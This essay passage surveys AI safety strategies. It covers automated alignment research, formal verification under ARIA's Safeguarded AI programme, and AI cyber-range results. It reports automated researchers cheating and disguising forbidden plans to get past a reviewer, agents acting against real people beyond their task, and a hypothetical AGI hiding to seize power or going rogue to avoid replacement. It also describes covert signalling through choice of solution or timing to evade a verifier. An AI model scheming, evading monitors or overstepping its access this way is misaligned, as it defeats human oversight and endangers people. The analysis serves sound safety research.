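Carlsmith would accept help from AI systems before people have solved alignment. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which this is both useful and fairly safe, because the systems can greatly improve the three capacities but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. If developers can hold back only for a limited time, he sees a case for waiting until the sweet spot to do so, when AI systems can make use of the time. He does not think the case is conclusive, since early restraint may make later restraint easier, and he finds it reasonable to distrust people who race toward dangerous capabilities and promise to stop at the last moment.

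Yudkowsky's argument that no weak system can perform a pivotal act does not by itself rule out the sweet spot, because Carlsmith does not need any single task to be decisive. He expects improvements to come from very many actions by many agents, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Together, these actions would still have to be enough for safety, and he does not estimate whether they would be.

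He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety work in particular. Systems capable enough to help may already be capable of taking over. He also worries that AI systems will acquire the skills needed for capabilities research before those needed for safety research, and that developers will devote too little AI labour to safety even if they could devote more.

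### Whether ordinary defences could hold

Some of the work Carlsmith describes would protect the world from rogue AI that others release. It includes better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue activity, tools that detect manipulation, and faster vaccines and diagnostics. Ordinary AI systems competing in the economy would also leave less money and influence for a rogue one to gain, though he doubts this is the best use of effort.

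In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that ordinary defensive measures would suffice. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes one way they could fail even if alignment works and each AGI does what its owner wants. In this scenario, more and more people own an AGI that can improve itself, and eventually one owner tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI builds self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and stays hidden until it has a working weapon. Secure networks would not stop it, because it would not need to break into them.

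A hidden factory still needs energy, raw materials and time, so monitoring might detect it. But the monitoring would have to cover almost everywhere, which again raises Yudkowsky's questions about who does it and what happens to countries that refuse.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that striking first makes sense only for someone who cannot realistically defend against an attack. If people can build molecular machines that reliably defeat hostile ones, they have at least as much reason to build that defence as to attack. But an attacker can choose the weapon. A superintelligence that expected to lose with molecular machines would use something else, so the defenders have to be good enough in every field that matters.

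Rogue systems might also appear early, while they are still weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of success. A few failed attempts would teach defenders a lot and might persuade governments to act. But an AI system that expected its successor to share its goals would have less reason to hurry, and the owner in the scenario above would have no reason to order an early attempt.

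Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more hopeful about living with a hostile system. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He thinks humanity could similarly survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones had far more computing power and found each dangerous technology first.

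One reader replied that the number of people a single evil person can kill seems to grow with technology. Barak answers that large attacks are disproportionately harder to carry out, so the last step to killing everyone remains very difficult. This may be true of attacks by people, which are his only examples. His argument also depends on the hostile system's share of the world's power staying small, but in the hidden AGI scenario that share grows without anyone noticing.

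### No single moment to prepare for

Barak also rejects a plan in which developers first build an expert AI researcher, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He expects no discrete "AGI moment". AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, industries adopt them at different speeds, and people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, much as economists date a recession. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, companies will already be using AI widely where it can do great harm.

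He also wants layers of defence, as in computer security, and doesn't expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem. Some of these layers take years to put in place. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks came in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If an AI system discovered such a flaw today, people would still be slow to replace old software.

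Barak argues that developers should always spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety, instead of saving the effort for a special period like Carlsmith's sweet spot. Waiting for the sweet spot has the advantage that AI labour is worth more later, but somebody has to notice that the period has begun. If progress is as uneven as Barak expects, AI systems might reach the sweet spot for software security years before they reach it for alignment research. Carlsmith allows for this possibility. Work on securing software could then start at once.

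### Testing automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done partly at Anthropic, provides the best recent evidence about the safety loop. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and helping users who trick a model into breaking its rules. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip, and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results.

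The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. It combined three to five public tests so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

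For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

Anthropic illustrates the difference with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20% on average. This compares the best of many automated attempts with the average person. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best method, which Anthropic puts only 20% ahead. The researchers also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result,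 and they do not treat it as a direct comparison. The result does suggest that agents can search through ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the study paid people.

A second experiment is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, because a weaker system worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the researchers measured this result with Petri, an automated audit that puts models through simulated conversations, and the agent had improved the model's score on that same audit. Unlike in the main experiment, they had no separate test.

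These results measure progress on safety failures for which tests already exist. They do not show that agents can find unknown failures, or that the improvements last through long training on other tasks. Even complete success would mainly extend one developer's safety range. Anthropic has released the code, which makes the methods easier for other developers to adopt, but a careless developer can ignore them. The study did not test whether AI systems can help governments agree, monitor each other or defend against someone else's rogue AI, and a pivotal outcome probably needs at least one of these.

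The study also does not settle whether AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. Anthropic writes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment research as much. A developer's figure for how much of its AI research its systems carry out would not answer this, because the figure could rise if AI sped up capabilities work while safety work waited for people. The figure would have to cover the two kinds of research separately, and measure useful results as well as the amount of work.

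### Mistakes that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the rest of safety research may be harder to hand over to AI. They worry about a developer using one generation of AI systems to judge whether the next is safe. They assume that the systems are not secretly working against the developer, but the judgment could still be badly wrong because it involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people are poor at checking. For example, somebody has to decide how well a good score on an honesty test predicts what a far more capable system will do once it has real power.

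People make such mistakes too, but according to the paper, those made by AI systems will probably be harder to find. Developers train these systems to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They may also be unlike any mistake a person would make. One of the paper's examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

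Automated researchers can also share blind spots, which makes their combined evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four safety tests has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four pass it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If instead there is a 5% chance that all four share a flaw that lets the system through, the overall chance is at least 5%, about thirty times higher. A developer that overlooked this possibility would be far too confident, even if it had described each test correctly.

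Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same model in hopes of a luckier score, but some agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported method. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so if one copy considered a trick acceptable, the other might have too. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

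In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research cannot rely on this, because a developer that trusts a wrong safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

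## How verified control of infrastructure works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property. A short program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, whereas a reviewer can easily miss a mistake in an AI system's safety research. Dalrymple (davidad) wants to use these proofs so that AI systems nobody trusts can still help run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, whose failure would endanger many people.

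*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general approach, Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI), a family of designs in which software checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification, relative to a model of the world. The paper argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

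### From a proposed action to a certificate

A GSAI system that controls a piece of infrastructure would work roughly like this:

1. *Propose.* An AI system proposes a control action, such as opening a valve for one minute.
2. *Predict.* A world model, which is a mathematical description of the equipment and its surroundings, gives the range of things that could follow.
3. *Compare.* A safety specification lists the states that must not occur.
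4. *Verify.* A verifier tries to prove that the action cannot lead to a forbidden state, or that the probability is below some limit. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate and the action goes ahead. If it fails, the action never reaches the equipment.
5. *Monitor.* A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If the readings leave the predicted range, it hands control to a simple backup controller.

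GSAI's defenders want to prove things about the actions an AI system proposes, so the system itself can remain a black box. They largely agree with Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that nobody can prove much about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Finding a proof about an action may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check one.

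The backup controller sometimes has to do more than switch the system off. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that cutting the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop.

### A water tank

Suppose that an AI system controls the inflow to a water tank whose level must stay at or below 90 units. In the world model, inflow is at most 5 units a minute and customers use at least 1, so the level can rise by at most 4 a minute. The backup controller needs 2 minutes to close the valve, and the model assumes that water flows in at the full rate until then.

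The level can rise by 8 while the valve closes, so the backup can keep the tank safe if the level is 82 or below when the valve starts to close. The AI system requests one more minute of full inflow, which could add another 4. The verifier therefore approves the request only if the level is 78 or below.

The certificate can be a very short argument about one total, which is the current level plus 4 for every minute until the valve could be fully closed. At a level of 78, with one minute of inflow and two of closing remaining, the total is 78 + 12 = 90. Each minute, the level rises by at most 4 and the remaining time falls by one minute, so the total never increases. Once the valve is closed, the total equals the level, so the level cannot have passed 90. Anyone can check this argument without knowing the AI system's reason for adding the water.

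Now suppose a repair crew shuts the outlet and demand falls to 0, a case the model excluded. The level rises by 5 a minute for three minutes and reaches 93, so the guarantee fails. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that customers always use some water.

The monitor may trigger the backup too late. After the first minute it reads 83, which is higher than is possible under the model, and it starts the backup. Closing the valve takes two more minutes, and the tank still reaches 93. To keep the level at or below 90, the monitor would need to detect the problem within 24 seconds. A level reading once a minute is too infrequent for that, but a flow meter on the outlet could work. Engineers therefore need a separate argument that signs of a wrong model will appear early enough for the backup to act.

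The example also shows why designers prefer short time horizons. If the verifier had to approve ten minutes of full inflow at once, it could do so only when the tank level was 42 or below. By checking again every minute, it can let the AI system use far more of the tank. This works because the backup can still undo the danger at each check, so it would not work for an action whose harm appears only after it is too late to reverse.

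### Soundness and completeness

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) written within a year of the original paper, relies heavily on the difference between soundness and completeness. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. GSAI needs a sound model, but the model doesn't have to be complete. For example, it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature.

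Designers look for a sound overapproximation, a model that includes every behaviour that can really occur and may include some that can't. The tank model allows any pattern of demand that stays at or above 1, instead of predicting when people will take showers, and the verifier has to show that the tank is safe under every such pattern. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general, since an accurate and readable model of people may be impossible to build.

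A cautious model makes the verifier refuse some safe actions. If the level is 80 and customers are using 3 units a minute, three more minutes of inflow would raise it only to 86, but the verifier would refuse because the model allows demand to drop to 1. Engineers could have avoided the overflow by letting the model's demand fall to 0, but then the highest level at which the verifier allows one more minute of inflow drops from 78 to 75. If the level sensor can also be wrong by 2 units, that limit drops to 73. A model that allows for every conceivable fault is sound but useless, because the verifier has to refuse everything.

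### Grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a yes-or-no proof, like the one for the tank. A sound bound on a probability is weaker, for example a proof that the chance of an overflow this month is at most 1%. A calculation that would converge on a correct bound if it ran forever is weaker still. At any point it may have missed a rare but disastrous case, though its answers become more trustworthy the longer it runs.

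Dalrymple and colleagues rate verification methods from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough that people can read and check it themselves. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and automated tools that search for inputs that cause failures are in the middle. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, users can tell after a limited time how much the method has left unchecked.

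Every grade is relative to the model, so a planner also needs to know how often the model is wrong. According to the paper, if the chance that the model fails in any one step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe. Suppose the chance that demand at the tank falls below 1 is at most one in a million per minute. The tank then has a probability of at least 99.86% of staying safe for a day, but the lower bound for a year is only about 59%.

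The real chance is better than this, because low demand matters only when the tank is nearly full. Still, a 99% yearly guarantee that rests on this rule alone requires a model that fails no more than about once a century. The engineers couldn't establish a rate that low by watching one tank for a few years. They would have to argue for it from how the pipes and pumps work, or from the records of many similar tanks.

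### What engineers have already verified

Parts of aviation and railways already use formal methods, and engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers. GSAI's supporters most often cite an example from computer security, a fully verified microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, on which all other programs depend.

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this kind of software against attackers. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by teams of security testers. The tests used real systems, including a manned helicopter.

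This is good evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers, but attackers have broken into some verified systems through hardware attacks such as Rowhammer.

Verified software remains rare mainly because it takes so much labour to produce. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the work behind seL4 and HACMS as highly labour-intensive, with little that could be automated. Ammann adds that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. If, for example, the effort grew with the square of a program's length, a program ten times as long would need a hundred times the work. Specialists who can do this work are also scarce, so a water company could not simply hire enough of them to verify all its software.

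### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to lower this cost is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. davidad launched it in 2024 with the broader aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He wanted this to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

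ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three parts, for tools, machine learning and applications, and began with a £3.5 million funding call for the tools. It then funded 22 theory projects on the mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and certificates. In 2025 it offered another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, which was expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The applications were to include energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

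For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned an £18 million grant to one non-profit organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It then cancelled the grant and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and he would probably have turned down every applicant.

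ARIA then changed the programme's applications, cancelling the second phase of its work on physical systems and moving its main effort to cybersecurity. The existing teams could finish their first phase. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the rapid advance of AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use systems might not become openly available. Ammann gives the related reason that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper restrains only those who use it, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack. By the end of April 2026, Ammann had taken over as director, and davidad had become an adviser.

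davidad's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many connections that now run over the internet, and the firewall would protect those connections. This is a different kind of protection from the one in the tank example. A verified firewall could stop an intruder from sending commands to the valve, but it would not prove that the legitimate commands keep the water below 90.

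The cybersecurity funding call opened in May 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, it offered "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified components, and a "red team" £2 million to £3 million to attack them. The blue teams work in eight-week sprints and have to state which attackers and assumptions their proofs cover. They must aim for software good enough for real use.

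By early December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had described what the projects would do but had not reported any results. Among the earlier teams, one working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies. This is useful preparation for having an AI system run a supply chain under a guarantee, which the team had not yet done. The programme is due to end in late 2027, but Ammann hopes others will go on to develop its most important applications.

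### AI-assisted proof in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's new plan depends on AI systems becoming good at writing proofs, and they have improved quickly. In early 2025, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems that require proofs a computer can check, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year. That November, *Nature* published work by Hubert and colleagues on formal reasoning at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, which Ammann lists among the programme's foundations.

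Writing proofs is a good task for AI because a proof checker can verify the result without human judgment. Some of the automated safety researchers cheated to raise their scores, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat. davidad points out that a program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they include, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

AI systems have also become much faster at writing software. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that people's ability to check such software has not kept up. Part of the problem is that today's proof software was built for people, who work slowly and one at a time. ARIA wants to replace it with something closer to a shared database that lets many AI agents work in parallel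 and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof.

These advances help less with the earlier step of deciding what to prove. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification, and that if only a superintelligence could overcome them, help would come too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that AI assistants can suggest parts of a model and look for surprising cases that its human authors forgot. For example, an assistant might well have asked what happens to the tank when demand is zero. Ammann partly agrees with Dickson, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to examine carefully.

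Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could work with the users of an old program to determine what it is supposed to do, then write a verified replacement. For a translation from one programming language to another, the old program can serve as the specification. But an AI system that mistakes a bug for a feature will include the bug in the specification, and the proof will then show that the new program has it too.

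In 2026, it was still unclear whether these methods could secure large, widely used programs. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether they are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, in which organisations worldwide fixed their software before the year 2000. It leaves the question open and says that ARIA intends to find out.

### Whether a proof about a model protects the real system

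Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which was guaranteed only to run its onboard software as designed. The guarantee did not cover the landing on Mars, or even a short circuit in the computer.

Defenders reply that a sound overapproximation does support conclusions about the real system, and that the monitor and the backup add protection if the model is wrong. They also note that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that GSAI at least makes people write them down. This is an advantage because an engineer who reads "demand is at least 1" can question it.

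But the reply describes what a model has to be like without showing that people can build one for a complicated system. One of the defenders' examples is a table-tennis robot, which Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but the defenders concede that nobody has proven a limit on the errors. A comment under the post, which the replies attribute to Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. This objection is too strong for a tank or a firewall, where engineers control most of what matters. But nobody has yet answered it by building a model of a national power grid, with its weather, markets and human operators, and showing that the model is sound.

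Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good models must be possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well. They may be right, but the system's knowledge could be in a form that people cannot read or check, and it might exist only once the dangerous system does.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. The tank example suggests an answer, since the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. Real-world safety therefore depends partly on a monitor and a backup reacting in time, and a proof that assumes the model is accurate does not show that they will.

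Dickson's second objection is that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data on its starting state. The defenders have the stronger argument on infrastructure. The tank's verifier needs only an upper limit on the water level, which a sensor with a known margin of error can provide. The objection is stronger in biology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to rule out dangerous viruses by checking whether any of their proteins could help them enter a human cell, but acknowledges that this is beyond current abilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the GSAI paper, suggests a more modest approach, in which a safety board lists the permitted DNA sequences and the proof covers only whether a synthesis machine keeps to the list. His version needs much less data because the board has already made the difficult judgment about which sequences to permit.

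### What the specification leaves out

A specification can be correct but leave out something important. An AI system could satisfy the rule about 90 units by keeping the tank empty, which would leave the town without water. Engineers can add a minimum level, but then closing the valve is no longer always safe, so they have to redesign the backup. People might also care about water quality, pipe pressure and the cost of pumping, and each of these needs its own rule and a model detailed enough to check it.

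As in davidad's earlier plan, the defenders ask only for limits on particular states, not for a full account of human values. They add that people can read and dispute such limits more easily than rules an AI system has absorbed in training. This approach is reasonable for equipment with a well-defined job, but they concede that it fails for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

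One reader asked what share of economically valuable work GSAI could cover, and how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested limiting how much information the AI system can pass to people, and the post contains a version of this idea. If the verifier can prove that a solution is the only correct one, the AI system can only give the answer or withhold it, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of solution.

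However, control problems usually have more than one solution. If an AI system can choose among eight safe valve settings each minute, its choices can carry 3 bits a minute, or 4,320 a day, which is enough for a short paragraph of text. The post's alternative to eliminating this flow of information is to cap it. A reader pointed out that the system could also send signals through its response time or energy use, and nobody in the discussion answered this point.

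Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use well-understood, closed systems to argue that GSAI is feasible, but argue that it is important because guarantees are needed for current and near-future AI in general. This objection is weak against a proposal to verify a valve controller or a firewall, but it is a serious problem for anyone who treats success with firewalls as evidence that GSAI could make a general-purpose AI system safe.

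### Whether it is the same machine

Dickson's last objection is that a customer cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. Its circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Defenders suggest using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues would go further and build systems from simple sensors and chips, each with its own proof based on physics.

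Cryptography can show that nobody has swapped the certificate or altered the software, but it cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed. The defenders accept that the hardware has to be trustworthy too. Someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to this system rather than another. In May 2026, Ammann's thesis still listed this problem as unsolved and in need of further research. Governments face the same problem when they want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

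Hatfield-Dodds called GSAI "vaporware" and said he would like to see a demonstration that might make him lose his bet against it. Another reader thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters had not promised major projects so soon. ARIA's eight projects could now provide such a demonstration. Attacks by ARIA's red team should be especially informative, because an attacker who gets into a verified component will usually have found an omission in the model or specification, or a way the hardware behaves differently from the model.

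## Whether securing infrastructure helps a pivotal process

Even if ARIA's teams succeed and a water company can buy a controller or firewall that withstands skilled attackers, that alone would not show that the work brings a pivotal outcome closer. In January 2025, more than a year before she took over ARIA's programme, Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such work could bring one closer.

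### Ammann's argument

The argument takes up only a few lines of a long post. In steps, it runs:

1. Verified systems make critical infrastructure secure.
2. Rogue people and rogue AI systems can then do less large-scale damage.
3. Society therefore keeps its ability to make decisions while advanced AI arrives.
4. Relations among the states, companies and other parties stay stable.
5. These conditions help with "enabling pivotal processes".

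Ammann lists the last three side by side and says the second is "plausibly critical" for them. They are easier to test as a chain, because governments that cannot make decisions or trust each other are unlikely to carry out a pivotal process.

Most of the post defends the first step. Her examples include verified hardware, software without exploitable bugs to replace existing software, protection for power, water, transport and supply chains, and a defence against engineered diseases. Each application would be narrow, but she expects the same method could produce a great many of them.

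She also says GSAI is meant only for AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears may well be more capable than that. A planner who expects such a system within a few years has much less reason to accept the argument.

### The threat in 2026

AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks since Ammann wrote. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that AI agents try to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude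 Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test network built around an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and had no defenders, and the models started with access to them.

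In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

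Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and it lacked the cloud services, real users and old equipment that most organisations have. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

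Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The results support Ammann's view that infrastructure needs better protection, but they do not show that verified software is the right kind of protection. Zero Energy relied on conventional measures such as single sign-on and a separate workstation for administrators. The router example also points to a limit of her approach, because even a router with flawless, verified code would have applied the wrong settings unless its engineers had verified the settings too.

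Only Cooling Tower concerned industrial equipment, but defenders have produced some related evidence. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, they estimate that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders can use such reconstructions to test their equipment, but attackers would also benefit from the time saved.

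AI agents have also acted against real targets without authorisation. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. It paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. CyberScoop quotes AISI's explanation that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the safeguards, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. The incident shows that agents sometimes misuse access people give them, but it is weaker evidence that they can get through a barrier designed to stop them.

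None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, did not cause one. However, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that the agency expects AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years.

### Whether a catastrophe needs weak infrastructure

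Attackers can get into systems without exploiting software bugs. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large UK organisations began with public-facing applications, remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. The last two work even if the software has no bugs, because an intruder who logs in with an engineer's password looks like the engineer.

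How much verification helps here depends on what the engineers verified. A verified firewall would let the intruder in, because the password is correct. A verifier that checks each command, like the one on the water tank, would still block any command that would make the tank overflow, whoever gave it. That protection lasts until the intruder persuades or bribes someone who can change the safety specification.

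A rogue AI might also leave infrastructure alone. It could earn money legally, rent computing power, pay people to work for it and persuade officials to give it more authority. The AGI with the hidden factories, described earlier, might even prefer to keep the power on. Verified infrastructure would do little to stop any of this.

Ammann's second step is therefore sound for disasters in which an attacker disrupts or misuses essential services. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is one of these, because a cyberattack sets off the final collapse. If the attack failed, society would still face the mass unemployment and distrust that made it fragile, but would have more time to deal with them. The argument is much stronger for a planner who worries about this kind of collapse than for one who expects a superintelligence to take over by stealth.

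### How much has to be covered

Suppose a country has 20 critical sites and has verified 18 of them. An attacker cannot breach a verified site but has an independent 50% chance of breaching each of the other two. If one breach is enough for a disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If a disaster requires ten simultaneous breaches, the chance is zero, since only two sites are open to attack.

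| Sites verified, out of 20 | Chance of disaster if one breach is enough | Chance of disaster if it takes ten breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% | 59% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 0 |
| 18 | 75% | 0 |
| 19 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If it takes ten breaches, verifying the first few sites brings most of the benefit, and the country can stop after eleven. If one breach is enough, verifying the first ten sites achieves almost nothing, and three-quarters of the benefit comes from the last two.

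A government can sometimes change which column it is in by raising the number of breaches that a disaster requires. Backup generators, spare parts and manual controls all do this. For example, a single breach at a power station is much less dangerous if operators can quickly cut the station off and supply its customers from elsewhere. Such measures may therefore do more to make partial verification worthwhile than verifying a few more sites would.

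The example understates the risk in two ways. An attacker who cannot get into the 18 verified sites may put more effort into the other two. If the chance of breaching each of those two rises to 0.7, the chance of disaster when one breach is enough rises from 75% to 91%. The verified sites may also share a weakness that the proofs' assumptions rule out, such as a flaw in a chip they all use. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding such a flaw and breaching all 18 at once, the chance of a disaster that requires ten breaches rises from zero to at least 2%. Verifying one design and using it everywhere takes less work than verifying many designs, but makes this kind of failure more likely.

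Most countries probably start near the top of the table. Ammann gives no figure for how much critical infrastructure runs on verified systems, but ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual report suggests that much work remains. Energy companies still use many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and a security executive complains that default passwords are still a problem. Some of this equipment is hard to patch, and replacing it with verified equipment would usually be much more work.

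### DNA screening and antibodies

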